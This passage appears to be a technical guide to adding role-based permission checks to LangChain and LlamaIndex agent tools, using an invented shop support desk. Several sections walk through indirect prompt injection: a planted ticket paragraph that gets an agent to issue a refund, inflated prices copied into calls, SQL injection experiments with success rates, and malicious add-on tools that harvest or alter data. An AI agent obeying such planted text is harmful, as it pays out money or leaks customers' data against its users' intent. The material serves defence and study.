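# Role-based access control for LangChain and LlamaIndex agent tools

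## What agent tools, roles and injected prompts are

Role-based access control for agent tools means deciding, in ordinary program code, which functions a language model may run on behalf of which user. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next step. If a developer has supplied the functions, that step can be looking up a customer's record, sending an email or deleting an account. LangChain and LlamaIndex are open-source frameworks for building agents, and giving an agent such a function takes a few lines of code in either one. Unless the developer also writes a permission check, the function runs with whatever rights the application holds, no matter who the user is.

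In an invented online shop, support staff type requests into a chat window, and an agent carries them out with eight tools. A tool is a function that the developer offers to the model with a name, a description and an argument schema, which lists the values the function takes and their types.

| Tool | Arguments | What it does |
| - | - | - |
| `search_help` | query | Searches the shop's help articles |
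| `read_ticket` | ticket_id | Returns the text of a customer's support ticket |
| `reply_ticket` | ticket_id, text | Posts an answer to the customer who opened the ticket |
| `read_customer` | customer_id | Returns a customer's name, address and orders |
| `send_email` | to, subject, body | Sends an email from the shop to any address |
| `issue_refund` | order_id, amount | Pays money back for an order |
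| `export_customers` | none | Writes the whole customer list to a file |
| `delete_customer` | customer_id | Erases a customer's record for good |

`reply_ticket` and `send_email` both send text outside the shop, but a reply reaches only the person who opened the ticket, while an email can go to anyone. `read_ticket` brings in text that strangers wrote, so it is less harmless than it looks.

### The agent loop

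LangChain describes a typical agent as a loop that calls a model and then runs whatever tools the model requested. In the LangChain blog post *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*, Runkle (2026) describes an agent as "an LLM, running in a loop, calling tools."

Suppose a support worker asks the agent to read ticket 4812 and tell the customer when the parcel will ship. The application sends the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the worker's message and the descriptions of the eight tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names `read_ticket` and gives 4812 as the ticket number. The model produces only this request. The framework then finds the Python function of that name and runs it inside the application, using the application's own database connection.

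The framework adds the function's return value, the ticket's text, to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may next request `search_help` to find the delivery times, then `reply_ticket` to post the answer. When the model returns ordinary text without a tool call, the loop ends and the worker reads the text. A model can also request several tools at once. In LlamaIndex, if the developer sets the `return_direct` option on a tool, the loop instead stops after that tool runs and its output goes straight to the user.

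Access control is best applied between the request for a tool call and its execution, when the developer's own code can run and refuse the call. In LangChain, this code is called middleware, and Runkle gives "a business rule that shouldn't be left to the model" as one reason to use it.

### What the model receives of a tool

In both frameworks a tool begins as a plain Python function. The shop's refund tool might look like this in LangChain, where `payments` stands for the shop's connection to its payment provider:

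```python
from langchain.tools import tool

@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Pay money back to a customer for an order. Amount in euros."""
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return f"Refunded {amount} euros on order {order_id}."
```

According to LangChain's *Tools*, by default the function's name becomes the tool's name, the text in triple quotes becomes its description, and the type hints (`str`, `float`) define the argument schema. The model receives only this information, so it doesn't see the line that moves the money or the key that the payment provider accepts. The function also never checks who the user is, so anyone who can get the model to request `issue_refund` with an order number gets a refund.

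LlamaIndex works similarly. Its `FunctionTool` class wraps an existing function, infers the schema, and takes the name and description from the function unless the developer overrides them. LlamaIndex's *Tools* also shows how to use `tool.metadata.get_parameters_dict()` to print the parameter schema sent to the model provider, so a reviewer can quickly see which arguments the model fills in.

LlamaIndex warns that a tool's name and description strongly affect whether the model chooses the tool and what arguments it writes. The framework passes the description to the model as text but doesn't enforce any restrictions in it. Developers sometimes write "for managers only" in a description to restrict a tool. This makes improper requests less likely, perhaps much less likely, but the function still runs for anybody.

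A tool often needs facts that the model should not control, especially the user's identity. An application can supply these through runtime context, which is data that it passes to an agent run and that the model does not write. In LangChain, a function can take a special parameter named `runtime`, which the framework fills in and leaves out of the schema. One example tool in LangChain's documentation reads the current user's ID from the runtime context and returns that user's balance, so the model cannot name a different account. Another, which illustrates long-term memory, takes `user_id` as an ordinary argument that the model writes, so anyone who can influence the model's output can influence whose record the tool returns. This is harmless in a demonstration, but the same code in a support desk would let someone choose whose data to open by sending a chat message.

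### LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex

LangChain Inc makes both LangChain and LangGraph. LangChain appeared in October 2022 as a quick way to build an application around a language model. LangGraph followed in January 2024 because, according to Runkle, developers of more complex agents needed more control. Runkle calls LangGraph a runtime and LangChain a framework. The runtime executes an agent's steps, saves its progress and can pause it while a person answers a question. The framework is built on top of the runtime and provides connections to model providers and a ready-made agent loop, through a function named `create_agent`. Most developers who use LangChain agents therefore run LangGraph too, though LangChain notes on the package's page that they don't need to know LangGraph for basic use.

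Developers can also use LangGraph without LangChain and define their agent's steps as a graph themselves. Middleware is part of LangChain's ready-made agent loop, so a permission check written as middleware does not run when the same tool is used in a custom graph. The same company's Deep Agents package carries less of this risk, since Runkle describes it as the core LangChain agent plus a set of middleware.

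LlamaIndex is a separate project. Its core package developed around retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Liu (2025), in *llama-index-core 0.14.5*, still names RAG as the most notable use of the package's building blocks. LlamaIndex now has its own agents, which run without LangGraph. However, its *pypi llama-index-core 0.14.14* (2026) lists support for LangChain 1.x among that February's changes.

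In late November 2026, the newest releases were langchain 1.5.2 (18 November), according to the aggregator Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and langgraph 1.2.24 (20 November), according to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026). LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* (2026) lists llama-index-core 0.14.24 on 19 August. These version numbers go out of date quickly. LangGraph alone had twelve releases between 5 October and 20 November, so a team that relies on a framework's hooks for security should pin its versions and rerun its permission tests at each upgrade.

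LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 1.0 of both LangChain and LangGraph to October 2025. Tutorials written before then often pass data to tools through older methods such as `InjectedState`, which LangChain now advises developers to replace with the `runtime` parameter. LangChain 1.4.0, released in September 2026, added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call tools hosted on other servers. With MCP, some of an agent's tools may be functions that the shop's developers didn't write.

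### Authentication, authorization and roles

Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorization determines what that user may do. When a worker logs in to a shop's support desk with a password and a code from her phone, the software authenticates her. When she asks to issue a refund, the software checks whether she is allowed to and either authorizes or refuses the request. A system can authenticate users well and still skip authorization, and this mistake is easy to make with agents. The application has the user's identity from the login, but the agent's tools don't receive it unless the developer passes it to them.

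A second login takes place when `read_customer` queries the customer database. The database authenticates whoever is connecting, which is usually the application, using a key shared by all its users. It then authorizes the query according to the application's rights and has no record that the request came from a trainee.

Role-based access control (RBAC) organises authorization by role: an administrator defines a few roles, grants permissions to them, and gives each person one or more roles, instead of listing what each person may do. In the formal model, a user can hold a role without having it active, and a request goes through only if one of the user's active roles permits it. The support desk has three roles: `viewer` for people who follow the work, such as trainees; `support` for the staff who answer customers; and `manager` for whoever runs the desk. When a support worker becomes a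 manager, the administrator changes her role without editing any permissions. A reviewer who wants to know what managers can do reads one short list instead of a list for every employee.

In this scheme, roles belong to the agent's users, and the model has no role of its own. The same agent, with the same eight tools in its code, should be able to do more for a manager than for a viewer. The permission check, which runs outside the model, enforces this difference. It takes an identified user and a requested action and returns yes or no.

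A role determines whether a worker may send email, but not whether she meant to send a particular email. With ordinary software that question rarely comes up, because she pressed the button herself. With an agent, the request comes from a model that has been reading other people's text, which may have led it to request something she didn't intend.

### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads, which the model follows as if its user had given it. For example, a customer's ticket might complain about a late parcel and then tell the assistant to email the customer list to an outside address. A person would see that this line comes from the customer and carries no authority, but a language model can't reliably do so, because it receives the system prompt, the worker's request and the ticket as one sequence of tokens (word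 fragments) and computes its output from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the model's response to these markers is learned, so it can fail on wording that the training did not cover.

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program would pass it to the database to run. The remedy was to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models offer no such separation. Even an ideal separation would be hard to define for a support desk, because tickets consist largely of requests that the agent is supposed to help with. "Please send the invoice to my new address" is both data about what a customer wants and an instruction that someone at the shop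 may properly carry out.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described the attack in full in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers already knew of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile text. Work on GPT-3, for example, had shown that a user could divert an application from its purpose or get it to reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the attacker need not be the user. Anyone who can place text where an application is likely to retrieve it can try to steer the model, and the user becomes the victim. The researchers compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat (which then ran on GPT-4), code-completion engines and their own test applications.

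The delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues list fit the support desk fairly well. In a passive injection, the attacker leaves the text where a search may find it, as could happen if an outsider managed to edit a help article that `search_help` returns. In an active injection, the attacker sends the text to the target, for example in a message to the support desk. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting the text in, for instance by hiding it in something the user copies from a web page. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could affect Bing Chat even when they were invisible to the person viewing the page. The injected text can also be a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

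These demonstrations are more than three years old, and the systems in them have since been replaced. How often an injection succeeds now depends on the model, the attack and the tools the agent can use. A low success rate helps, but an attacker can keep trying by opening as many tickets as they like. Greshake and colleagues attributed the problem to retrieval blurring the line between data and instructions. Their explanation applies to any agent that puts retrieved text and instructions into the same sequence, as LangChain and LlamaIndex agents do.

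They also described language models as "vulnerable gatekeepers to systems infrastructure", which is a reason to put a shop's access rules in code rather than in the system prompt. If the system prompt forbids emailing the customer list, the model reads that rule in the same sequence as the ticket's text, which can lead the model to ignore it. A permission check in code runs outside that sequence, so a hostile ticket can change which tool the model requests and what arguments it writes, but not who logged in or which permissions that person's role carries.

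## Finding the tools that act without a permission check

By default, neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex checks whether the current user may run the tool the model calls. Both validate part of the call, so a code reviewer can easily overlook the missing permission check. Suppose a trainee at the support desk, whose only role is `viewer`, types "refund 40 euros on order 7731", and the shop's developers haven't written any permission checks yet.

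### A refund through LangChain

The model receives the trainee's message and the eight tool descriptions, and returns a tool call like this one:

```python
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "args": {"order_id": "7731", "amount": 40},
 "id": "call_1",
 "type": "tool_call"}
```

The `id` links the tool's later result to this request. No field records who is asking.

According to LangChain's *ToolNode*, `create_agent` uses a LangGraph class of that name to execute tool calls. An older edition of the reference, LangChain's *Agents* from July 2025, gives a rough equivalent of the class in a few lines of Python. Two of them do the main work:

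```python
tool = tools_by_name[tool_call["name"]]       # find the function
observation = tool.invoke(tool_call["args"])  # run it
```

The current class also reports arguments that don't fit the schema. If the model writes "forty" as the amount, the result is a *ToolInvocationError*, LangChain's error for invalid arguments. `ToolNode` then describes the mistake to the model so that it can try again. But an amount of 40,000 passes just as 40 does, because both are numbers, and another customer's order number passes because it is a string.

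`ToolNode` has an optional parameter, `wrap_tool_call`, for a function that runs around each tool call and can refuse it. The default is `None`, so the trainee's request reaches `payments.refund`, and the payment provider pays because the shop's key is valid.

### The same refund through LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex's *Agent Classes* includes the source code of `AgentWorkflow`, which runs one or more agents, so a reviewer can follow the request step by step:

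1. `run_agent_step` collects the agent's tools with `get_tools` and passes them to the agent, which calls the model.
2. `parse_agent_output` sends out an event for each tool call in the model's answer, with the tool's name, arguments and identifier.
3. `call_tool` receives the event, collects the tools again and looks up the requested name. If no tool has that name, the model gets a message telling it to choose an available tool.
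4. `_call_tool` runs the function through `tool.acall(**tool_input)`, where `tool_input` holds the arguments that the model wrote.

None of these steps checks the user or compares the arguments with the schema. Python raises an error if a required argument is missing, but it doesn't enforce type hints at runtime. A refund function should therefore check that the amount is a positive number.

The frameworks also handle errors differently. LlamaIndex's `_call_tool` catches almost every exception and returns its text to the model. LangChain's `ToolNode` by default does this only for invalid arguments, and errors from inside the function stop the run. At the support desk, a failed database query in LlamaIndex could therefore put table names into the conversation. When a permission check refuses a call by raising an exception, LlamaIndex reports the refusal to the model, while LangChain by default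 stops the run.

`get_tools` can mislead a reviewer about which tools an agent has when the agent uses a tool retriever, an optional component that picks relevant tools from a larger collection. LlamaIndex queries the retriever with the user's message before the model call, and with the requested tool's name afterwards. The two searches can return different tools, so the framework may run a tool that wasn't in the list the model received. Because a retriever selects tools by relevance, developers shouldn't rely on it to restrict access to a tool.

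The second is the handoff tool, which LlamaIndex adds when a workflow contains several agents so that one can pass the conversation to another. Unless the developer sets `can_handoff_to`, each agent can hand over to every other agent in the workflow. To keep trainees from issuing refunds, a shop might have them talk to an agent with the reading tools and give the refund tool to a second agent. With the default setting, the first agent can still pass trainees on to the second.

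| Question about the tool call | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
| - | - | - |
| Does the agent have a tool with this name? | Checked | Checked |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | Checked | Not checked by `AgentWorkflow` |
| May this user run this tool? | Not checked | Not checked |
| May this user act on this order or customer? | Not checked | Not checked |

### Three examples from the documentation

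Developers often start from the code in a framework's documentation, but three current examples there would be unsafe in a support desk. Each one teaches something other than access control, so it is reasonable to keep it short.

LangChain's documentation uses a calculator to show how to give a tool a custom description. The function takes one string, `expression`, and returns `str(eval(expression))`. Python's `eval` evaluates any Python expression, so the tool accepts `open("settings.py").read()` as well as `2 + 2`. The schema allows both because it only requires a string. Restricting the calculator to certain roles would help little, because anyone who may use it can reach everything the application can reach, including the payment key. A safer calculator parses the expression and accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators. Further down the same page, LangChain recommends small, typed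 tools over sending arbitrary code to `eval`, though that passage concerns tools that run in the user's browser.

The calculator, like a tool that accepts a shell command or a database query, takes a single text argument that is really a program. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about what such a tool can do from its name and schema, and a rule about who may call it can't separate harmless calls from harmful ones.

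The second example is the long-term memory code mentioned earlier, in which the model writes the `user_id`. It has a tool for reading, `get_user_info`, and a more dangerous one for writing, `save_user_info`. The writing tool stores a name, age and email address under whatever ID the model supplies, and the store keeps them for later conversations. Someone who can influence the model could replace another user's email address, and a later session could then send mail to the new address.

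Both functions already have a `runtime` parameter, which they use to reach the store, so the repair is small. The reading tool can take the ID from the runtime context, as the balance tool on the same page, `get_account_info`, already does:

```python
@tool
def get_user_info(runtime: ToolRuntime[UserContext]) -> str:
    """Look up the current user's info."""
    user_id = runtime.context.user_id
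    record = runtime.store.get(("users",), user_id)
    return str(record.value) if record else "Unknown user"
```

The developer must also pass `context_schema=UserContext` to `create_agent` and supply the logged-in user's ID at each run.

A reviewer should check which part of `runtime` a function reads. LangChain's *ToolRuntime* lists several parts, including the context, which doesn't change during a run, and the conversation's state, which tools can change. One documentation example, `set_user_name`, writes a name chosen by the model to the state. If a permission check took the user's identity from such a field, the model could change who the user appeared to be.

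The model may still need to supply some IDs. A support worker deals with many customers, so `read_customer` has to accept a `customer_id` from the conversation. This is acceptable as long as the worker's own identity comes from the context and the code checks whether that worker may open the customer's record.

The third example, from LlamaIndex's documentation, connects an agent to Gmail. It creates a `GmailToolSpec`, a bundle of tools for one service, and gives the agent everything that `to_tool_list()` returns, without naming the individual tools. In the package's 2025 releases, these tools could load and search messages, create, update and read drafts, and send a draft. An agent meant only to summarise a mailbox could therefore also send mail from it by creating a draft and sending it.

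Bundles change between releases, so a developer should print the contents of the installed version and then select tools by name:

```python
spec = GmailToolSpec()
for t in spec.to_tool_list():
    print(t.metadata.name, t.metadata.get_parameters_dict())

allowed = {"load_data", "search_messages"}
tools = [t for t in spec.to_tool_list() if t.metadata.name in allowed]
```

LlamaIndex's Wikipedia example also takes one tool from a bundle, but by position, with `to_tool_list()[1]`. If a later release reordered the bundle, the same line would give the agent a different tool. If the developer selects tools by name instead, a renamed tool drops out of the list and a new one stays out until someone adds it. Neither method narrows the rights of the Google account behind the tools, so the developer has to review the account's access separately.

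### What the security policies leave to the developer

LangChain's *security policy* tells developers to limit an application's permissions to what it needs, and to assume that a model may do anything its credentials allow. If a database password allows deletion, for example, developers should assume the model may delete data, regardless of the prompt. LangChain recommends several layers of protection, such as read-only access combined with a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), since no single technique is perfect.

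The policy describes three risky kinds of agent access and suggests a limit for each: one directory for files, read-only keys for an external service that accepts writes, and only the necessary tables for a database. These limits protect against any user's mistakes, but they apply equally to everyone. A support desk can't adopt them all, because its managers need to issue refunds and delete records. When only some users need a dangerous tool, the developer has to write a check that distinguishes them from the rest.

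An outside researcher who found that the shop's refund tool lacks a permission check probably couldn't report it to LangChain as a bug. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* excludes issues that affect only LangChain's users and don't involve a vulnerability that LangChain controls. The missing check is in the shop's code, so the shop is responsible for fixing it.

LlamaIndex similarly excludes community-contributed tools from its bug rewards, which cover the core package and most integrations, according to a copy of its *Security Policy* archived in March 2025. The exclusion appears to cover Gmail, which the documentation gives as an example of a community-contributed bundle. The policy states that developers are "responsible for the security of their tools", but leaves some doubt about whether "developers" means the people who write a bundle or those who install it. A team that installs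 a community-contributed bundle should assume that nobody else has reviewed it.

The policy also excludes the experimental package, and usually code whose documentation already carries a security warning. LlamaIndex applied these exclusions in June 2024, according to *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) by the security company HiddenLayer. When HiddenLayer reported a problem, LlamaIndex replied that its policy exempted experimental code from CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). LlamaIndex said the policy also exempted a component called `evaporate` because it was already known to use `exec`, Python's function for running code from text.

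Many companies scan their software for packages with known CVEs. Such a scan may miss a dangerous function if the project treats it as documented behaviour, and it can't detect a missing permission check in the shop's own functions. A reviewer has to find both by reading the code.

### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls the general problem excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, describes it as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition covers model errors as well as attacks. OWASP names three causes, each with a different remedy.

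**Excessive functionality** means that the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that its job doesn't require. For example, an agent that only needs to read mail may have the whole Gmail bundle, or its calculator may be able to open files. OWASP also mentions tools that developers tried out and never removed. The remedy is to remove the function or replace it with a narrower one.

A tool has **excessive permissions** when it has more rights than it needs in the system it connects to. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool that only reads data connects to the database with an account that can also change and delete it. In another, a tool that should act for one user connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. The remedy may be a narrower account or a credential with the user's own rights.

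**Excessive autonomy** means that the agent takes high-impact actions without independent confirmation. For example, a manager may be allowed to delete customer records but not want the agent to delete a particular one. The remedy is to ask a person to confirm the action before the tool runs.

A missing role check fits best under permissions, since it gives every user the application's full rights. OWASP advises enforcing authorization in the systems behind the tools instead of relying on the model to decide what is allowed. A role check doesn't solve the other two problems. If the agent has a tool that nobody needs, writing a role for it is more work than deleting it and leaves the tool in place for an attacker to use.

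### The tool inventory

An inventory has one row for each tool, and a reviewer can fill it in as follows:

1. **List the tools the agent really has.** Searching the source code for `@tool` isn't enough, because both frameworks can turn plain functions into tools. In LangChain, `runtime.tools` holds the available tools while one of them is running. Middleware can add more, so the reviewer should also search for `request.override(tools=...)`. In LlamaIndex, `get_tools` returns an agent's tools for a given input, and the list should include every agent it can hand over to. Some model providers run built-in tools, such as web search, on their own servers, and these need rows too.
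2. **Record the effect and whether someone can undo it.** The reviewer reads the function down to the line that contacts another system. The description isn't evidence, since a developer may have written it long before the function's last change.
3. **Record the credential and its rights.** The system that issued the credential has the reliable answer. A variable named `readonly_db` may hold a password that can delete tables.
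4. **Record who supplies each argument.** Arguments in the printed schema come from the model. For values that the application supplies, the reviewer notes whether they come from the context or from state that a tool can change.
5. **Record where a permission check runs.** The entry should name a file and a line that compares the logged-in user with a permission before the effect happens. If the reviewer can't point to such a line, the entry is "none".

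The support desk's first inventory looks like this. The model supplies every argument.

| Tool | Effect | Can someone undo it? | Credential and its rights | What the model can write | Check on the user |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| `search_help` | Reads help articles | Nothing to undo | Help-index key: read | Any query | None |
| `read_ticket` | Brings a customer's text into the conversation | Only by starting a new conversation | Ticket account: read, reply | Any ticket number | None |
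| `reply_ticket` | Sends text to the ticket's author | No | Ticket account: read, reply | Any ticket number and text | None |
| `read_customer` | Reveals a name, address and orders | Not after someone has seen them | Database account: read, write, delete | Any customer number | None |
| `send_email` | Sends text to anyone | No | Mail account: send to any address | Any address, subject and text | None |
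| `issue_refund` | Pays out money | Only if the customer pays it back | Payment key: refund any order | Any order and amount | None |
| `export_customers` | Writes the whole customer list to a file | Only if nobody has copied the file | Database account: read, write, delete | Nothing | None |
| `delete_customer` | Erases a record | Only from a backup | Database account: read, write, delete | Any customer number | None |

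Three tools share a database account that can delete records, but two of them, `read_customer` and `export_customers`, only read from the database. Giving those two a read-only account would remove the excess permission without affecting any user, and would limit the damage from a bug in either function.

`export_customers` takes no arguments, so the model can't limit the export and every call writes out the full customer list. If managers can already export customers from another page, the shop should remove the tool from the agent. The support desk keeps it because its managers ask for exports by chat, so the tool needs a role check.

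The developers should write checks for `delete_customer`, `send_email` and `issue_refund` first. Each has an effect that is hard or impossible to undo, and the model chooses the target. These tools may also warrant human confirmation, even when the user's role permits the action. The check for `search_help` can wait if the help articles contain nothing confidential.

`read_ticket` also needs a note, because a ticket can contain an indirect prompt injection and the columns don't record that risk. The reviewer should mark any tool that reads outside content and consider it together with the tools that can send, pay or delete.

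The inventory goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool or upgrades a bundle. If it is kept in the same repository as the code, an automated test can compare it with the agent's tool list and fail when a tool is missing from the inventory.

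## How an injected prompt becomes a real action

A hostile ticket does harm only when the application runs the tool call that the ticket led the model to request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the call runs and has an effect outside the agent that the user didn't authorise. The attack fails if the model only reads the planted text, or if it requests a forbidden call and the application rejects it.

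### From ticket to refund

Suppose a customer buys a coffee machine for 380 euros, keeps it, and opens ticket 4830 to complain that it came late. Below the complaint, the customer adds a paragraph telling the shop's agent to refund order 7804 in full. A trainee whose only role is `viewer` asks the agent to summarise the morning's tickets. The shop still has no permission checks. The attack takes five steps, and each requires a particular condition.

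1. The attacker's text enters a place that a tool reads. This needs no misconfiguration, because a support desk has to accept messages from strangers. The shop can restrict who edits its help articles, but it can't close the ticket form.
2. The framework adds the text to the conversation, because `read_ticket` returns the whole ticket. If the tool returned only the order number and the type of complaint, the planted paragraph would stay out, but so would most of what makes a ticket useful.
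3. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 7804. For this to happen, the model has to follow the planted paragraph, and the refund tool has to be among the tools in this run. The shop met the second condition by offering all eight tools to every user.
4. The framework runs the function, since no permission check compares the trainee's role with the request.
5. The payment provider pays, because the shop's key can refund any order for any amount.

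Only the third step depends on how the model behaves. Code and settings determine the others, and the shop controls most of those.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) trace the same route from tool result to context to tool call in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. They attribute it to agents that by default "operate as a single principal with full access over all tools and data", where a principal is an identity to which a system grants rights. At the support desk, that identity is the application, so a customer with no staff account gains the application's power to pay refunds. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use its legitimate rights on the outsider's behalf.

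Developers often create the fifth condition early on. In *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, an opinion article without figures, RK (2026) attributes broad API keys and service accounts to the rush to get a demonstration working. The same keys then go into production.

Stealing the customer list would take more than one call, because `export_customers` writes a file inside the shop's systems and `send_email` has no argument for attachments. The attacker gets nothing unless the file is publicly reachable or the export function also returns its contents to the model. An attacker would do better with `read_customer`, which brings another customer's address into the conversation, and `reply_ticket`, which posts text to whoever opened the ticket, in this case the attacker. Neither tool was among the most urgent in the inventory, so a reviewer should also look for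 pairs in which one tool reads private data and another sends text out.

### Attacks without an instruction

In some attacks, the attacker supplies false information rather than instructions, and the agent uses that information while trying to do what its user asked. Kim and colleagues call this data injection. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds one whose steps install malware.

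A support manager might type "refund the customer in ticket 4830 what they paid". The ticket gives an inflated price of 830 euros for the coffee machine, and the model copies that number into the tool call. A filter that searches tickets for hidden commands would find none, and a role check would allow the refund because managers may issue them. The refund function itself should look up the price of the order and reject any refund above it.

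The agent also can't ignore everything in a ticket, since it often has to take the order number from there. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* distinguishes two ways outside text can shape a call. The text may fill in a detail of something the user has already asked for, such as the location of a report the user wants to send to a colleague, or it may add something new, such as a second recipient. The first is often necessary, but the second gives whoever wrote the text a power the user never granted.

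A role check can't distinguish a refund the user requested from one planted in a ticket. It would block the planted refund if a trainee had asked for the summary of the morning's tickets, but would allow it if a manager had asked.

### SQL injection through LangChain

The best-documented experiments on LangChain involve databases. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a small job-listings site with a chat assistant for *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. When a user asked a question, the model wrote an SQL database query, LangChain ran it, and the model wrote an answer from the results. The researchers tested a LangChain chain, which ran one query per question, and a LangChain agent, which could run several. Both used a database account that could execute any statement on any table.

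Researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times, using LangChain 0.0.189 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They later tested whether a read-only database account would stop the same attacks.

| Attack | Success with the chain | Success with the agent | Stopped by a read-only account? |
| - | - | - | - |
| User asks to delete a table | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| User asks to change someone's record | 100% | 100% | Yes |
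| User asks for the contents of a whole table | 100% | 100% | No |
| User gets a table deleted although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| User reads another person's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | No |
| Text planted in a job advert falsifies the answer to another user | 100% | 60% | No |
| Text planted in a job advert changes a person's email address | Not possible | 100% | Yes |

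In the first three attacks, the users simply asked for what they wanted. In the fifth, the application had put the logged-in user's ID in the prompt and told the model to return only that user's data. The attacker got around this by claiming to be someone else, which worked because the application let the model choose whose data to fetch.

The last attack is closest to the support desk's problem. An ordinary user asked for the descriptions of all the jobs, and the agent read the planted advert along with the others. The agent then changed a person's email address in the database to the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over that account. It answered the user's question but left out the planted advert, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

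Pedro and colleagues also added a chat assistant to an existing open-source shop application, filled the application with about two million book reviews, and reproduced all seven attacks. This time they planted the text in product reviews.

Five of the seven models the researchers tried were reliable enough to run both components. Every attack worked on all five, except the email attack on GPT-4, which the researchers couldn't reproduce. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack changed the address, but the agent either revealed the change in its answer or kept repeating the update without finishing.

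The 100% rates come from a deliberately weak configuration, in which the account had full rights so that the model would be the only safeguard. The rates therefore measure how well those models protected a database on their own, not how many real LangChain applications were open to attack.

The models are more than three years old, and GPT-4 already took more elaborate prompts to manipulate than the others. In that version of LangChain, the model wrote its steps as plain text under fixed labels, and some attacks imitated those labels to make the model continue as if a step had already finished. Current LangChain agents receive structured tool calls from the model, so imitating labels is probably less effective.

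Attacks on databases have changed less. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), an outside user's plain-language request still becomes SQL and runs through an account with access to every table. The paper treats the database as one of several older web components that an attacker can now reach through a model.

The last column of the table also depends less on the model than the success rates do, because a database rejects a deletion from a read-only account no matter which model wrote the query. But a read-only account doesn't stop one user from seeing another's data. The permissions in the study applied to whole tables, so an account that could read the table of users could read everyone's row. Pedro and colleagues therefore wrote a program that restricted each query to the current user's rows before it ran. This took about two milliseconds per query and stopped both attacks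 that read other people's data.

The support desk has no tool that accepts SQL, so planted text can only trigger calls to the eight functions. A developer can write a rule for each function.

### Tools that collect or alter other tools' data

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who supply a tool, whereas the attackers in those experiments wrote text. A developer installs the attacker's tool because it looks useful. It is described as helping with another tool, for example by preparing that tool's input. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so it tends to call the attacker's tool just before or after the other one.

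The add-on can then harvest the data the model passes to it, or pollute data by returning altered results. In one demonstration, an add-on that claimed to check locations for a flight search had an argument for the user's current address, which the model filled in from earlier in the conversation. In another, an add-on that claimed to validate financial data raised a stock's price by 10% before passing it on.

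To find out how many real tools were exposed to this, Li and colleagues built a testing program called Chord. They collected 281 tools from the public LangChain and LlamaIndex repositories between October 2024 and March 2025, and kept the 66 they could run without paid accounts or elaborate outside systems. For each of these, Chord had a language model write a malicious add-on, then ran five trials with the add-on meant to run before the real tool and five with it meant to run afterwards.

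| Result | LangChain tools | LlamaIndex tools |
| - | - | - |
| Tested | 37 | 29 |
| Agent also called the malicious add-on | 27 (73%) | 23 (79%) |
| Add-on harvested data | 27 (73%) | 21 (72%) |

Polluting succeeded for 68% of the tools. A tool counted as vulnerable after one success in five trials, and Chord could rewrite an add-on that did badly, both of which raise the totals. But most of the successes were repeatable. Among the vulnerable tools in each framework, the agent called the median add-on meant to run first in all five trials. For add-ons meant to run afterwards, the median was 60% of trials in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex.

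These figures assume that the developer has already installed a malicious tool. They don't show how common such tools are in the public repositories.

A role check gives little protection against a malicious tool. If the shop installed a malicious "address formatter" alongside `read_customer`, its support staff would need permission to use both. Every call would pass the check, while customers' addresses went to the tool's author. The shop has to catch the problem when it decides whether to install the tool.

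Reading the add-on's description at that point may not be enough. Li and colleagues showed that a tool can fetch its description from a remote server when it starts, so the model may later receive different text from what a reviewer approved. The automated test that compares the inventory with the agent's tools should therefore check names, descriptions and argument schemas in the running application.

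### Vulnerability records

The CVE catalogue has entries for several of these weaknesses. One of the earliest, MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), concerns the chain that Pedro and colleagues tested. In LangChain versions before 0.0.247, a remote attacker could obtain sensitive information through the `SQLDatabaseChain` component. The entry doesn't mention prompt injection, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), which covers a related flaw in the same versions and cites the same write-up, gives it as the cause. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the first flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and in October 2024 listed no known exploitation.

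A later LangChain entry shows how much a severity score can depend on permissions that the developer may not have set. The `GraphCypherQAChain` class has a model write queries for a graph database, which stores records as linked nodes. According to *CVE-2024-8309 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), prompt injection in version 0.2.5 could let an attacker read, change or delete data, including data belonging to other customers of the same service. NIST, which runs the database, scored the flaw 9.8, while huntr, the bug-bounty platform that registered it, scored it 4.9.

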